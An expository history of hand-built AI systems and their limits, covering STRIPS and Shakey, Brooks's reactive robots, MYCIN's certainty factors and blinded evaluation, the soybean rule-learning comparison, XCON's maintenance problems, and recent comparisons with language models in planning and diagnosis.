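Fikes and Nilsson (1971) timed STRIPS on three tasks set in four rooms and a corridor. It took 66 seconds of computing to plan how to push three boxes together, 113 seconds for turning on a light and 123 seconds for going to a spot in another room. None of the plans had more than six steps, and nearly four-fifths of the time went on proving things. In the plan for the light, the robot climbs onto a box, climbs off again, pushes the box to the switch and climbs back on. STRIPS had a heuristic that kept the search narrow, at the price of a pointless climb. (The real Shakey could not climb boxes at all.)

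Some researchers asked why anyone needed a planner for this, when a programmer could write such short procedures directly. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite, and that a robot needs to combine them to do tasks just outside that stock. This was an early answer to brittleness. They added that if a task lay too far outside the stock, the number of possible combinations would make a solution unlikely.

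### What Shakey could do, and where

Nilsson describes a demonstration in which someone typed an English instruction to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan that took Shakey through two doors to the box. The team then put another box in front of the second door. Shakey's camera detected it, and the software gave the new box a name and added it to the list of facts. PLANEX, the program supervising the plan, found that the same sequence of steps would work with different doors, and Shakey went round through another room.

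STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with blanks in place of the rooms and boxes. When the team then asked Shakey to move the new box away from the door, STRIPS reused four steps of the old plan as if they were a single action. Nilsson called this a form of learning. STRIPS had added a new procedure to the ones people had written, although it built that procedure entirely from pieces they had supplied.

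The surprise in the demonstration was limited. The robot's description of its surroundings contained 170 facts, a large number for the time, including which rooms might hold unknown objects. It listed only one such room, and the team put the extra box there. The software took pictures to check for obstacles in that room because its designers had foreseen that the robot might meet one.

They had also prepared the rooms for the camera. The objects were specially made boxes and wedges, painted plain red, grey or white. The team had switched from black to red because the range-finder needed more reflected light. The floor tiles had no visible markings, a dark moulding showed where the walls met the floor, and evenly spaced lights almost eliminated shadows. Even so, a program that looked for obstacles by detecting changes in brightness reacted to the texture of the tiles. The team had decided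 at the outset not to research vision extensively, and concluded that its first step towards a general ability to see was "very small indeed".

Shakey was also slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on a very good day it could make and carry out a plan for moving about and pushing blocks "over a period of hours". The project showed that a hand-built program could choose sensible actions for a real machine and recover from some failures, provided that people first simplified the world to fit the program's descriptions. Shakey's weak points were seeing and moving, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

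### The frame problem

STRIPS deleted and added facts to get round what researchers call the frame problem. An earlier SRI program had tried to plan by logical proof alone, and Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recalled how hard it was to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. If a robot goes through a door, logic alone does not imply that the boxes stay where they are. The program needs a statement that they do, and others about the lights, the walls and the remaining doors. Shakey had 170 facts and its demonstration used eight actions, so writing one statement for each pair could require up to 1,360 statements. General statements would shorten the list, but the designers would still have to get them right.

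Fikes and Nilsson instead assumed that an action changes only what its lists mention. This fails when an action has a side effect that the lists omit. If Shakey pushes a box with a lamp on it from room 2 into room 1, the program updates the box's location but still lists the lamp in room 2. The designers could handle some of these cases by recording which facts depend on others, so that moving a box also cancelled the conclusion that it was next to another box, but only for dependencies they had thought of.

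After STRIPS had planned to push two objects to two places, it could reuse the stored plan with the same object in both roles, and would then predict that the object would be in two places at once. The designers added a condition to prevent this. In their retrospective they called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and noted that STRIPS also assumed that only the robot's planned actions changed anything. Even so, most research on planning used their framework for many years.

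### Proofs that planning is hard

Even a planner with perfect descriptions can run out of time. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) argued that planners owed their efficiency to lists of additions and deletions, but that these lists drastically limited what the planners could be used for. The lists cannot directly describe a button that toggles a lamp, because the button's effect depends on whether the lamp is already on. Chapman's theorems suggested that no general-purpose planner could efficiently handle descriptions that allowed such effects.

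Even the simple lists allow very hard problems. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that planning with them is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Every known method for such problems needs time that grows exponentially in the worst case, and most researchers doubt that a fundamentally faster one exists. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, had already shown that the result holds even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects, or a single effect and any number of preconditions.

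A row of switches shows how a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The robot can flip switch 1 at any time. It can flip any other switch only if the one just before it is on and all the ones before that are off. All the switches start off, and the goal is to have only the last one on. With three switches, the shortest plan is to flip 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. Each extra switch doubles the number of steps and adds one, so n switches need 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Describing the problem with twenty switches takes forty actions, one for turning each switch on and one for turning it off, but the shortest plan has 1,048,575 steps.

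These are worst-case results. If the usual assumptions are right, they rule out a planner that is fast on every problem, but they do not show how often hard problems come up. A courier with a van and enough fuel can always deliver parcels one at a time, so finding a plan is easy, although finding the shortest one may be hard. Bylander also identified restricted kinds of planning that a computer can always do efficiently.

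The proofs apply to any program, whether people wrote its rules or training produced them, so they are not a reason to prefer learning over handcrafting either. A learned system might be better at recognising the easy cases, but it cannot be fast on all cases if no program can.

### Brooks's robots without a plan

Until the mid-1980s, most robot builders followed Shakey's design, in which the robot sensed the world, built a model of it, made a plan and then acted. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the world could change while the planner was still working, and one step with an unexpected result could make all the later steps inappropriate. Gat also mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

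Rodney Brooks, who argued from evolutionary time that sensing and movement come before reasoning, dropped the central model and the planner. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed building a robot from activities that run in parallel, each connected to the world through its own sensing and action. In his subsumption architecture, each layer is a network of very simple machines that send small messages along wires, and one layer takes over from another by replacing the message on a wire.

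Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans from offices at MIT, was the most ambitious result. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks described how one part of the control system drove the robot towards objects that looked like tables. Separate controls for the arm monitored the wheels and made the arm reach out when they stopped turning. Once sensors on the hand found a can, the arm placed a finger on each side of it. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers, and the arm then drew back. Nothing in the program represented the whole job of fetching a can, so the arm would also have drawn back if a person had put one in the hand.

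These robots were much faster than the planning ones. Gat described them "zipping around the lab" while the others were still working out their plans. But Herbert was very unreliable, and Gat found no record that it had ever fetched a can without a mistake. By 1998, no later robot of the same design had matched its abilities.

Avoiding a model of the world also caused problems. Sound from an ultrasonic sensor can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the robot stops detecting the wall. A robot with no memory may then drive into it, while one that remembered the wall could assume it was still there.

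Another cause was the amount of design work required. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by a researcher named Hartley, who found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones. Even a small change to a basic behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. The designers also had to find the cues that would trigger each behaviour. For example, a robot might recognise a door by a top right corner and a matching bottom left one, but this works only if the robot stays upright and the type of door doesn't change.

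Brooks's robots were as handcrafted as Shakey, and brittle for similar reasons. The two schools of designers disagreed mainly about what to build. The speed of Brooks's robots is evidence against making a central plan before every movement, but it doesn't show whether people can write intelligence by hand. Shakey also had some hand-written reflexes. Its designers gave it routines for pushing and for going to a place, with built-in error correction, and compared them to an animal's instincts.

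### Kirsh's objection

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) asked whether layered reflexes could ever produce human ability. He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. A concept here is a grasp of something that different situations have in common, which a creature can combine with other ideas and apply to things that are not present.

Kirsh agreed that reflexes could do a surprising amount. Someone doing a jigsaw can look for a piece that fits the gap, and a correct piece never causes trouble later. The method fails when the senses do not supply enough information to choose the next action. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity where this happens:

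- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events that are out of sight or still to come
- taking an outside view of a situation, as when following a recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as making room for a pot in a full refrigerator
- creating something, as in much of language and music

Making tea for guests combines several of these. Reflexes might manage the pouring and stirring. But someone has to work out how many cups, saucers and biscuits to bring, and how to arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour, because they can't see any of this by looking at the teapot.

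Brooks answered that reasoning with concepts is too slow for most actions. Kirsh pointed to speech, where people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second. These examples make a good case but don't prove it, and Kirsh accepted that nobody would know how far reflexes could go until someone built robots with hundreds of them. Human-level ability probably requires something like concepts. The objection leaves open whether people have to write those concepts or a machine can learn them.

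### Putting the planner back

Robot builders soon combined the approaches. Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, collected foam coffee cups and brought them to a light, using two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Gat reports that Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. Their layers passed input and advice to each other, whereas Brooks's layers overrode each other. But giving either robot a different task required rewriting its program.

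At least three groups then arrived at much the same solution. A fast controller links the sensors to the motors and keeps almost no memory. A sequencer stores a record of what has happened and selects which behaviour the controller should run. A slow planner runs separately and plans later actions. By 1998 this was the standard design, and it was still hand-built, since the controller usually drew on a library of behaviours that Gat calls "hand-crafted".

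In May 1999 NASA tried a related arrangement in space, putting a program called Remote Agent in control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers sent the program goals, its planner turned them into a schedule of activities, and its executive carried out the schedule and dealt with faults. A timing error in the executive's code interrupted the trial, which later resumed and met its objectives. A spacecraft suits a hand-built planner unusually well because its makers have a full description of its parts and little around it changes unexpectedly.

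Shakey's designers had to paint the boxes and choose the floor tiles, and a stranger's kitchen is much less predictable. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a learned model, π0.5, that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. The model takes in camera images and an instruction, briefly describes the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. This keeps the old division between deciding and acting, but both parts are mainly learned.

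### Language models against planners

Hand-built programs dominated planning from a formal description until very recently. Researchers now write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a descendant of the STRIPS notation. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in this language, 45 in each of eight domains. Some involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The language models could not use other software, and a separate program checked their plans.

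Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The researchers also replaced every meaningful name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string so that the names provided no clues. This makes no difference to a planner, but it reduced Gemini's total to 231.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
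|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting data on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
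| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Each system won four domains, so the overall lead depends partly on which domains the researchers chose. Gemini often identified four of the scrambled domains, including Sokoban, from their structure, and similar problems in its training data may have helped it. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and scrambling the names in those four domains reduced its total by only seven tasks.

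The models' improvement over time is more striking than the margin. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. This fits Sutton's argument, although the planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips and, as Corrêa and colleagues put it, "orders of magnitude more energy". The test accepted any valid plan. Planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan, because some of them can guarantee it.

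The same researchers have also used language models to improve planners. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had the models write heuristics as Python code. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system for problems that involve numbers. A language model writes the heuristic in code that people can inspect and test, and a conventional search program then uses it without calling the model again. In many cases this approach matched the best planners for such problems. The search program still checks every step against the stated rules, so a bad heuristic can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

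## Diagnosis by rules: MYCIN and the soybean experiment

A program that gives medical advice does not have to see or move as Shakey did, because a doctor examines the patient and types in the findings. Medicine was therefore a fairer test of whether people can write down expert judgement. The best-known attempt was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s. It advised doctors on antibiotics for two severe infections, bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord).

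Doctors often have to treat these infections a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism. They choose drugs that will work against every organism that is likely or especially dangerous, and MYCIN had to do the same.

### How MYCIN reached a prescription

MYCIN had about 450 rules and another 1,000 facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project. The inference engine worked backwards from the possible organisms and prompted the doctor for any information the rules could not supply. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

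This kept the questions relevant, but the builders had to add small pieces of common sense. One rule was that a male patient is not pregnant, so that the program would not ask questions relevant only to pregnancy. Some gaps remained. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, once told MYCIN that a sample came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted the claim.

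MYCIN avoided the explosion of possibilities that planning programs faced. A patient might need treatment for six organisms, and there are about 3.7 billion ways to choose six from MYCIN's list of 120. The program never searched these combinations, because it weighed the evidence for each organism separately and kept those with enough support. It then looked for drugs that would cover all of them, allowing for factors such as the patient's age and allergies. The builders wrote most of that last step as specialised procedures, because if-then rules were poorly suited to comparing whole prescriptions.

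### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had been definite, but the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore attached a certainty factor to each rule, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, the combined factor is

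CF = a + b(1 − a)

David Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives an example. Watson, who likes practical jokes, telephones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. His call supports the conclusion that the alarm is ringing, with a certainty factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, then reports the same thing, with a factor of 0.9. The combined factor is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95. The second call removes nine-tenths of the doubt left by the first, and the order of the calls makes no difference.

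The builders had to revise the scheme as they went along. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes how MYCIN at first added up the evidence for and against an organism separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine rules might bring the support for an organism to 0.999, and a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would cut this to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so it could drop an organism that nearly all the evidence favoured. From about 1977 it used a different formula for conflicting evidence, which leaves the same organism above 0.99.

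The factors also combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it was. *Pseudomonas* bacteria often cause fatal infections in people with burns and resist most common antibiotics, so the rules gave these bacteria extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered them.

### What the formula assumes

In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), Heckerman worked out when the formula is correct. He used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. On one interpretation, a positive factor a corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − a), and MYCIN's formula is equivalent to multiplying these ratios. Watson's 0.5 becomes 2 and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 becomes 10. Their product is 20, which converts back to 0.95.

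This multiplication is valid in probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the conclusion is true, and often they aren't. Suppose radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster, and each report has a factor of 0.8. The formula combines them into 0.992. But if all three copied one source, the combined factor should still be 0.8, because the copies add no evidence.

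MYCIN's builders knew that their rules broke this assumption. They wrote overlapping rules so that a missing test result would not ruin the diagnosis. When all the results were available, the program could count the same evidence twice, and the rule writers had to allow for this when they set the factors. The assumption is even harder to satisfy when there are more than two competing explanations, and an unknown organism could be any of dozens.

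Heckerman's other objection concerned chains of rules. Suppose that one rule takes a ringing alarm as evidence of a burglary, and another takes an earthquake as evidence that the alarm is ringing. If Mr Holmes hears about an earthquake on the radio, the program raises its confidence that the alarm is ringing, and therefore its confidence that there was a burglary. A person would think a burglary less likely, since the earthquake explains the alarm. Designers using MYCIN's kind of rules would need a separate rule for each combination of observations to get this right. Three yes-or-no observations have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024.

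Rules were attractive mainly because an expert could add them one at a time. But in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz argued that uncertain rules look like separate modules but seldom behave like them. Shortliffe later described the limits of his own scheme in an article with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommended belief networks because they represent explicitly how causes and effects depend on one another. People can also write belief networks by hand, so the flaw in MYCIN's notation does not count against handcrafting in general.

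In practice the flaw had little effect on MYCIN's prescriptions. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the factors in the rules. When they rounded to the nearest fifth, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1 (and the matching negative values), the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be somewhat wrong about the organism and still recommend the right drug. The builders acknowledged that the flaw might have mattered more in a program that had to name the single best diagnosis.

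### The blinded evaluation

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) avoided this problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. Five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from written summaries. They could consult any books and had no time limit. MYCIN worked from the same summaries, and Yu and colleagues added each patient's actual treatment to the comparison.

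Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
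| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The judges often disagreed with each other, so MYCIN's 65 per cent is not as low for an expert as it looks. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four marked it unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well. The treatment that patients actually received also covered every treatable organism, but it used more drugs. The hospital's doctors prescribed two or three in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

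Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism involved the same case of tuberculous meningitis. One clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. MYCIN checked for such clues every time, and once somebody had written rules for a rare disease, they stayed in the program.

The study is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists at this task, but weak evidence that MYCIN was better than they were, because there were only ten cases and its lead over the highest-rated specialist was two ratings out of 80. The test also suited a program, because people had already examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written them down, and every case was one of meningitis. A doctor on a ward has to examine the patient and decide which findings matter alone, without knowing in advance what kind of disease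 the patient has.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders intended to test it in a hospital but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. Some of the obstacles were technical. MYCIN ran only in a version of the programming language Lisp that needed the kind of computer found in research laboratories. Doctors had to type in test results that were already stored on other computers in the same building, and they could enter an important fact only when the program prompted them for it. MYCIN also covered too little beyond its two kinds of infection to be worth its cost.

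MYCIN faced practical obstacles that better equipment would not have removed. Doctors preferred to telephone a specialist and discuss the case. They remained legally responsible for the treatment, and many in teaching hospitals did not want help choosing antibiotics, whether or not they needed it. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, but the project still needed research in both medicine and computing. After the first three years, only the computing research received grants. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders admitted that they had been naive to expect doctors to adopt a program just because it met a need and performed well.

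Hospitals did not reject MYCIN for giving bad advice, so its absence from the wards is weak evidence about whether people can write down a specialist's knowledge. The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped with cancer treatment and fit doctors' routines more closely. In one experimental version, the doctor entered a treatment plan and the program interrupted only if that plan was clearly worse than its own.

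### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

MYCIN's narrowness was a more serious problem for hand-built AI, because every new disease needed new rules. MYCIN's builders came to believe that the critical difficulty in making expert systems was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and laborious transfer of knowledge from experts to a program.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints messages the group exchanged in February 1976, which show why the work was slow even though typing rules was easy. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, wanted many weak clues to add up to a diagnosis and gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Clancey objected that nobody could judge such small factors without considering how the rules would combine. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without disrupting Yu's, and reported a Stanford professor's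 warning that specialists elsewhere would disagree with the numbers. The best solution the group found for disagreements between experts was to put one person in charge of the whole rule base.

They also looked for ways to avoid the interviews. Editing programs let experts correct rules themselves, but in more complicated fields the experts had less time to spare, and knowledge engineers still had to do most of the work. The group considered having a program read medical journals, but concluded that rewriting the articles in language simple enough for the program would take as much thought as writing the rules.

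Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh to cover all of internal medicine. After about 15 person-years of work, it had profiles of some 500 diseases. Each profile listed the disease's signs and symptoms, with scores for how strongly each one suggested the disease and how often it occurred in patients who had it. In 1982 they tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I found 25 of these, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35.

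That was impressive for such a wide field, but the developers judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause. Adding more disease profiles would not have fixed these faults. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, worked more like an electronic reference book and left the diagnosis to the doctor. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested it and three similar programs on 105 cases. The programs included the correct diagnosis among their suggestions in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program. They also made many irrelevant suggestions, but some of the others were useful and had not occurred to the experts.

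### Written rules against learned ones

The Dreyfus brothers' account of skill implies that experts may be better at judging cases than at explaining how they do it. If so, a program might learn better rules from an expert's decisions than the expert can state. Ryszard Michalski and his colleagues at the University of Illinois tested this on soybean diseases.

They made two sets of rules for the same task. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain that the first came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. Each rule gave 80 per cent of the score to significant signs and 20 per cent to confirming ones. In one example, a plant showed six of the seven significant signs of downy mildew and one of the two confirming signs, so it scored

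0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.79

The system offered a diagnosis from these rules if the score was above 0.65, so one missing sign did not rule a disease out.

A learning program produced the second set from cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. It started with one case of a disease and looked for a general combination of conditions that fitted that case but no case of any other disease. It then repeated the search from a case not yet covered, until it had covered every case of the disease.

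*Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared the two sets of rules on 15 diseases. The program learned its rules from 290 cases, and both sets then diagnosed 340 others. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6 per cent of these, and the expert's rules in 71.8 per cent. Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen had published an earlier version of the experiment in 1976, in which the learned rules scored over 99 per cent and the expert's rules 83 per cent.

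Both sets of rules used the same kinds of observation and faced the same test, so neither factor explains the large gap between them. But the learned rules still depended on experts, who had chosen what to record about each plant and supplied the diagnoses. The experiment therefore compared two ways of getting knowledge from experts, asking for their rules and collecting their decisions, and the decisions proved more useful.

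The test cases also came from the same collection as the training cases, which favours a method that fits itself to the collection. One learned rule for purple seed stain had two alternative sets of conditions, and one of these required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. It did not mention the colour purple, which a pathologist would presumably have included. Such a rule could work well on a fixed list of diseases but fail when a new disease damaged the seeds without affecting the leaves.

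The published figures are also open to doubt. Michalski's group chose a separate scoring method for each set of rules by experiment, so the figures partly reflect those choices. Marion Edwards, a British researcher whose notes Bloedorn (1992) forwarded in *Soybean data explanation*, could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules from the public version of the data. That version differed from the original and contained contradictions. For example, it listed 144 plants with normal stems as having fallen over, probably because somebody had swapped "yes" and "no". Edwards also found a disease for which the expert's rule required normal or high rainfall and the learned rule required normal or low rainfall, and could not tell which was right. These problems don't show that the original result was wrong, but they make the size of the gap between the two sets of rules less certain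 than which set did better.

Arie Ben-David and Eibe Frank reached a different result in 2009, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, when they compared a working expert system for credit scoring with dozens of learned models. Most of the models were not significantly more accurate. Some beat the expert system when Ben-David and Frank treated the credit grades as points on a numerical scale, but none did when they treated the grades as separate categories. They considered separate categories more appropriate because the grades had an order but no fixed distance between them. They also pointed out that researchers mostly publish comparisons in which the learned system wins.

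Credit scoring suits hand-written rules because lenders have long agreed on which facts about an applicant matter, and those facts are few enough for a person to weigh. The soybean rules, by contrast, had to combine 35 observations to distinguish 15 diseases, some of which look alike.

Comparisons of this kind give both systems the same recorded facts and measure only the step from those facts to a decision. They leave out the labour of writing rules or collecting cases and keeping them up to date. They also do not test learned systems that can work from raw text or images, without people first reducing each case to a short list of observations.

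### Diagnosis with language models

Language models have since removed that restriction. They learn from very large amounts of text, including medical text, and can read a case history as a doctor wrote it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested them on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same source INTERNIST-I's developers had used. Each case began with a short description, and the model or doctor had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. Experienced general doctors were right in 20 per cent of cases on average, while Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, was right in 80 per cent, and in 85.5 per cent when set up for maximum accuracy.

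The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not use search engines, consult reference books or ask colleagues. Yu and colleagues had let the people compared with MYCIN consult any book they wanted. The cases were also rare and difficult, and a general doctor would normally refer many of them to a specialist. Even so, the system covered the whole range of medicine without anyone writing a profile of each disease. The researchers did add some structure by hand, instructing the model to play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, challenging them and watching the cost of tests. This reduced the cost of the tests by 70 per cent compared with using o3 alone.

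*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study published the same year by Robert Korom and colleagues, examined 39,849 visits by ordinary patients to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which ran the clinics, had developed a decision-support tool with OpenAI. The tool checked the clinician's notes during the visit and gave a warning when it detected a possible mistake, much as the experimental version of ONCOCIN had done. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The results that patients reported afterwards showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Penda also had to coach its staff to act on the warnings.

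## XCON: the cost of keeping rules up to date

In January 1980, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began regularly using an expert system to configure computers. The researchers who built it called it R1, and the company called it XCON, for "expert configurator". Unlike MYCIN, which was never used on hospital wards, XCON stayed in use long enough to show how much work it takes to maintain a large set of rules.

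### Turning an order into a computer

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An order for its VAX-11/780 typically listed about 90 components from a range of 420. Before assembly, somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add anything missing, and draw diagrams showing where each part went. About a fifth of orders were incomplete.

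The constraints described in McDermott's *R1* (1980) show that one extra part could affect much of the machine. Suppose an order has a single channel for disk and tape drives, and the channel is full with eight devices. One of them is a "master" tape drive that already controls the maximum of seven "slave" drives. The customer then asks for one more slave drive.

1. The master cannot control eight slaves, so one of them needs an extra part that turns it into a second master.
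2. The channel would now have nine devices, so the order needs another channel, with its own adaptor and power supply.
3. If the order already had three adaptors, the fourth requires an extra cabinet.

Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this job and failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the amount of knowledge involved, much of which was not written down. Experts could describe the main stages of the work, but they tended to remember the exceptions only when they saw a wrong result, which makes it very hard to plan a fixed procedure in advance. McDermott wrote two parts of R1 as ordinary procedures because the experts swore that they had told him everything relevant. They had not, and he later replaced the procedures with rules.

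### Working forwards

R1 kept its production rules separate from a database of component descriptions. A third store, the working memory, held the current state of the job, including the parts on the order, their positions so far and the current subtask. The program repeated a short cycle:

1. Find all the rules whose conditions match the working memory.
2. Choose one of them.
3. Carry out its action, which changes the working memory, so that different rules may now match.

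An average order took about 1,056 cycles and two and a half minutes of computing. MYCIN worked backwards from possible organisms, but R1 had no list of possible answers to test, so it worked forwards from the order and built up a single configuration. One of its rules, in paraphrase, is:

> IF the current subtask is assigning power supplies, and a module of any type is in a cabinet at a known position, and the cabinet has space for that module's power supply, and a power supply is available, THEN put the power supply in that space.

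A more specific rule covers one type of module, an adaptor that also needs a voltage regulator. Its conditions are much the same as the general rule's, but it also requires a regulator to be available, and it installs both parts. Whenever the adaptor rule matches, the general rule matches too. McDermott wrote R1 in a language called OPS4, which settled such conflicts automatically. If one rule used all the items in working memory that another used, plus others, OPS4 chose the rule that used more. The adaptor therefore got its regulator, although neither rule mentioned the other.

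R1 hardly ever had to undo a step, even though about three different rules could follow each rule and a configuration took some 800 steps before R1 printed its results. People who configured machines by hand often had to go back, especially if they were new to the job. McDermott avoided this by arranging the subtasks so that each decision affected only parts of the machine that R1 had not yet configured. Newell and Simon had hoped that knowledge would reduce the need for search in this way.

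The exception was fitting circuit boards into boxes, where the best electrical sequence might not fit the space. R1 tried the best sequence first, then worse ones, and finally added another box. It needed more than one attempt in only two of 20 sample orders.

### How accurate it was

In the autumn of 1979 Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. Over the next few months R1 configured more than 300 further orders, and all but nine of the results, about 97 per cent, were acceptable.

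That rate did not last. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders, although Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90 per cent right. The reports were split fairly evenly among five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in entering the order, and false alarms. If the split was exactly even, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders and wrong component descriptions another 8 per cent.

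McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Orders had also become more complex, and more factories were using the program. In the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied every time and another third never applied. A situation that occurs in one order in a hundred has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 50 orders, so the original test could easily have missed many of the faults.

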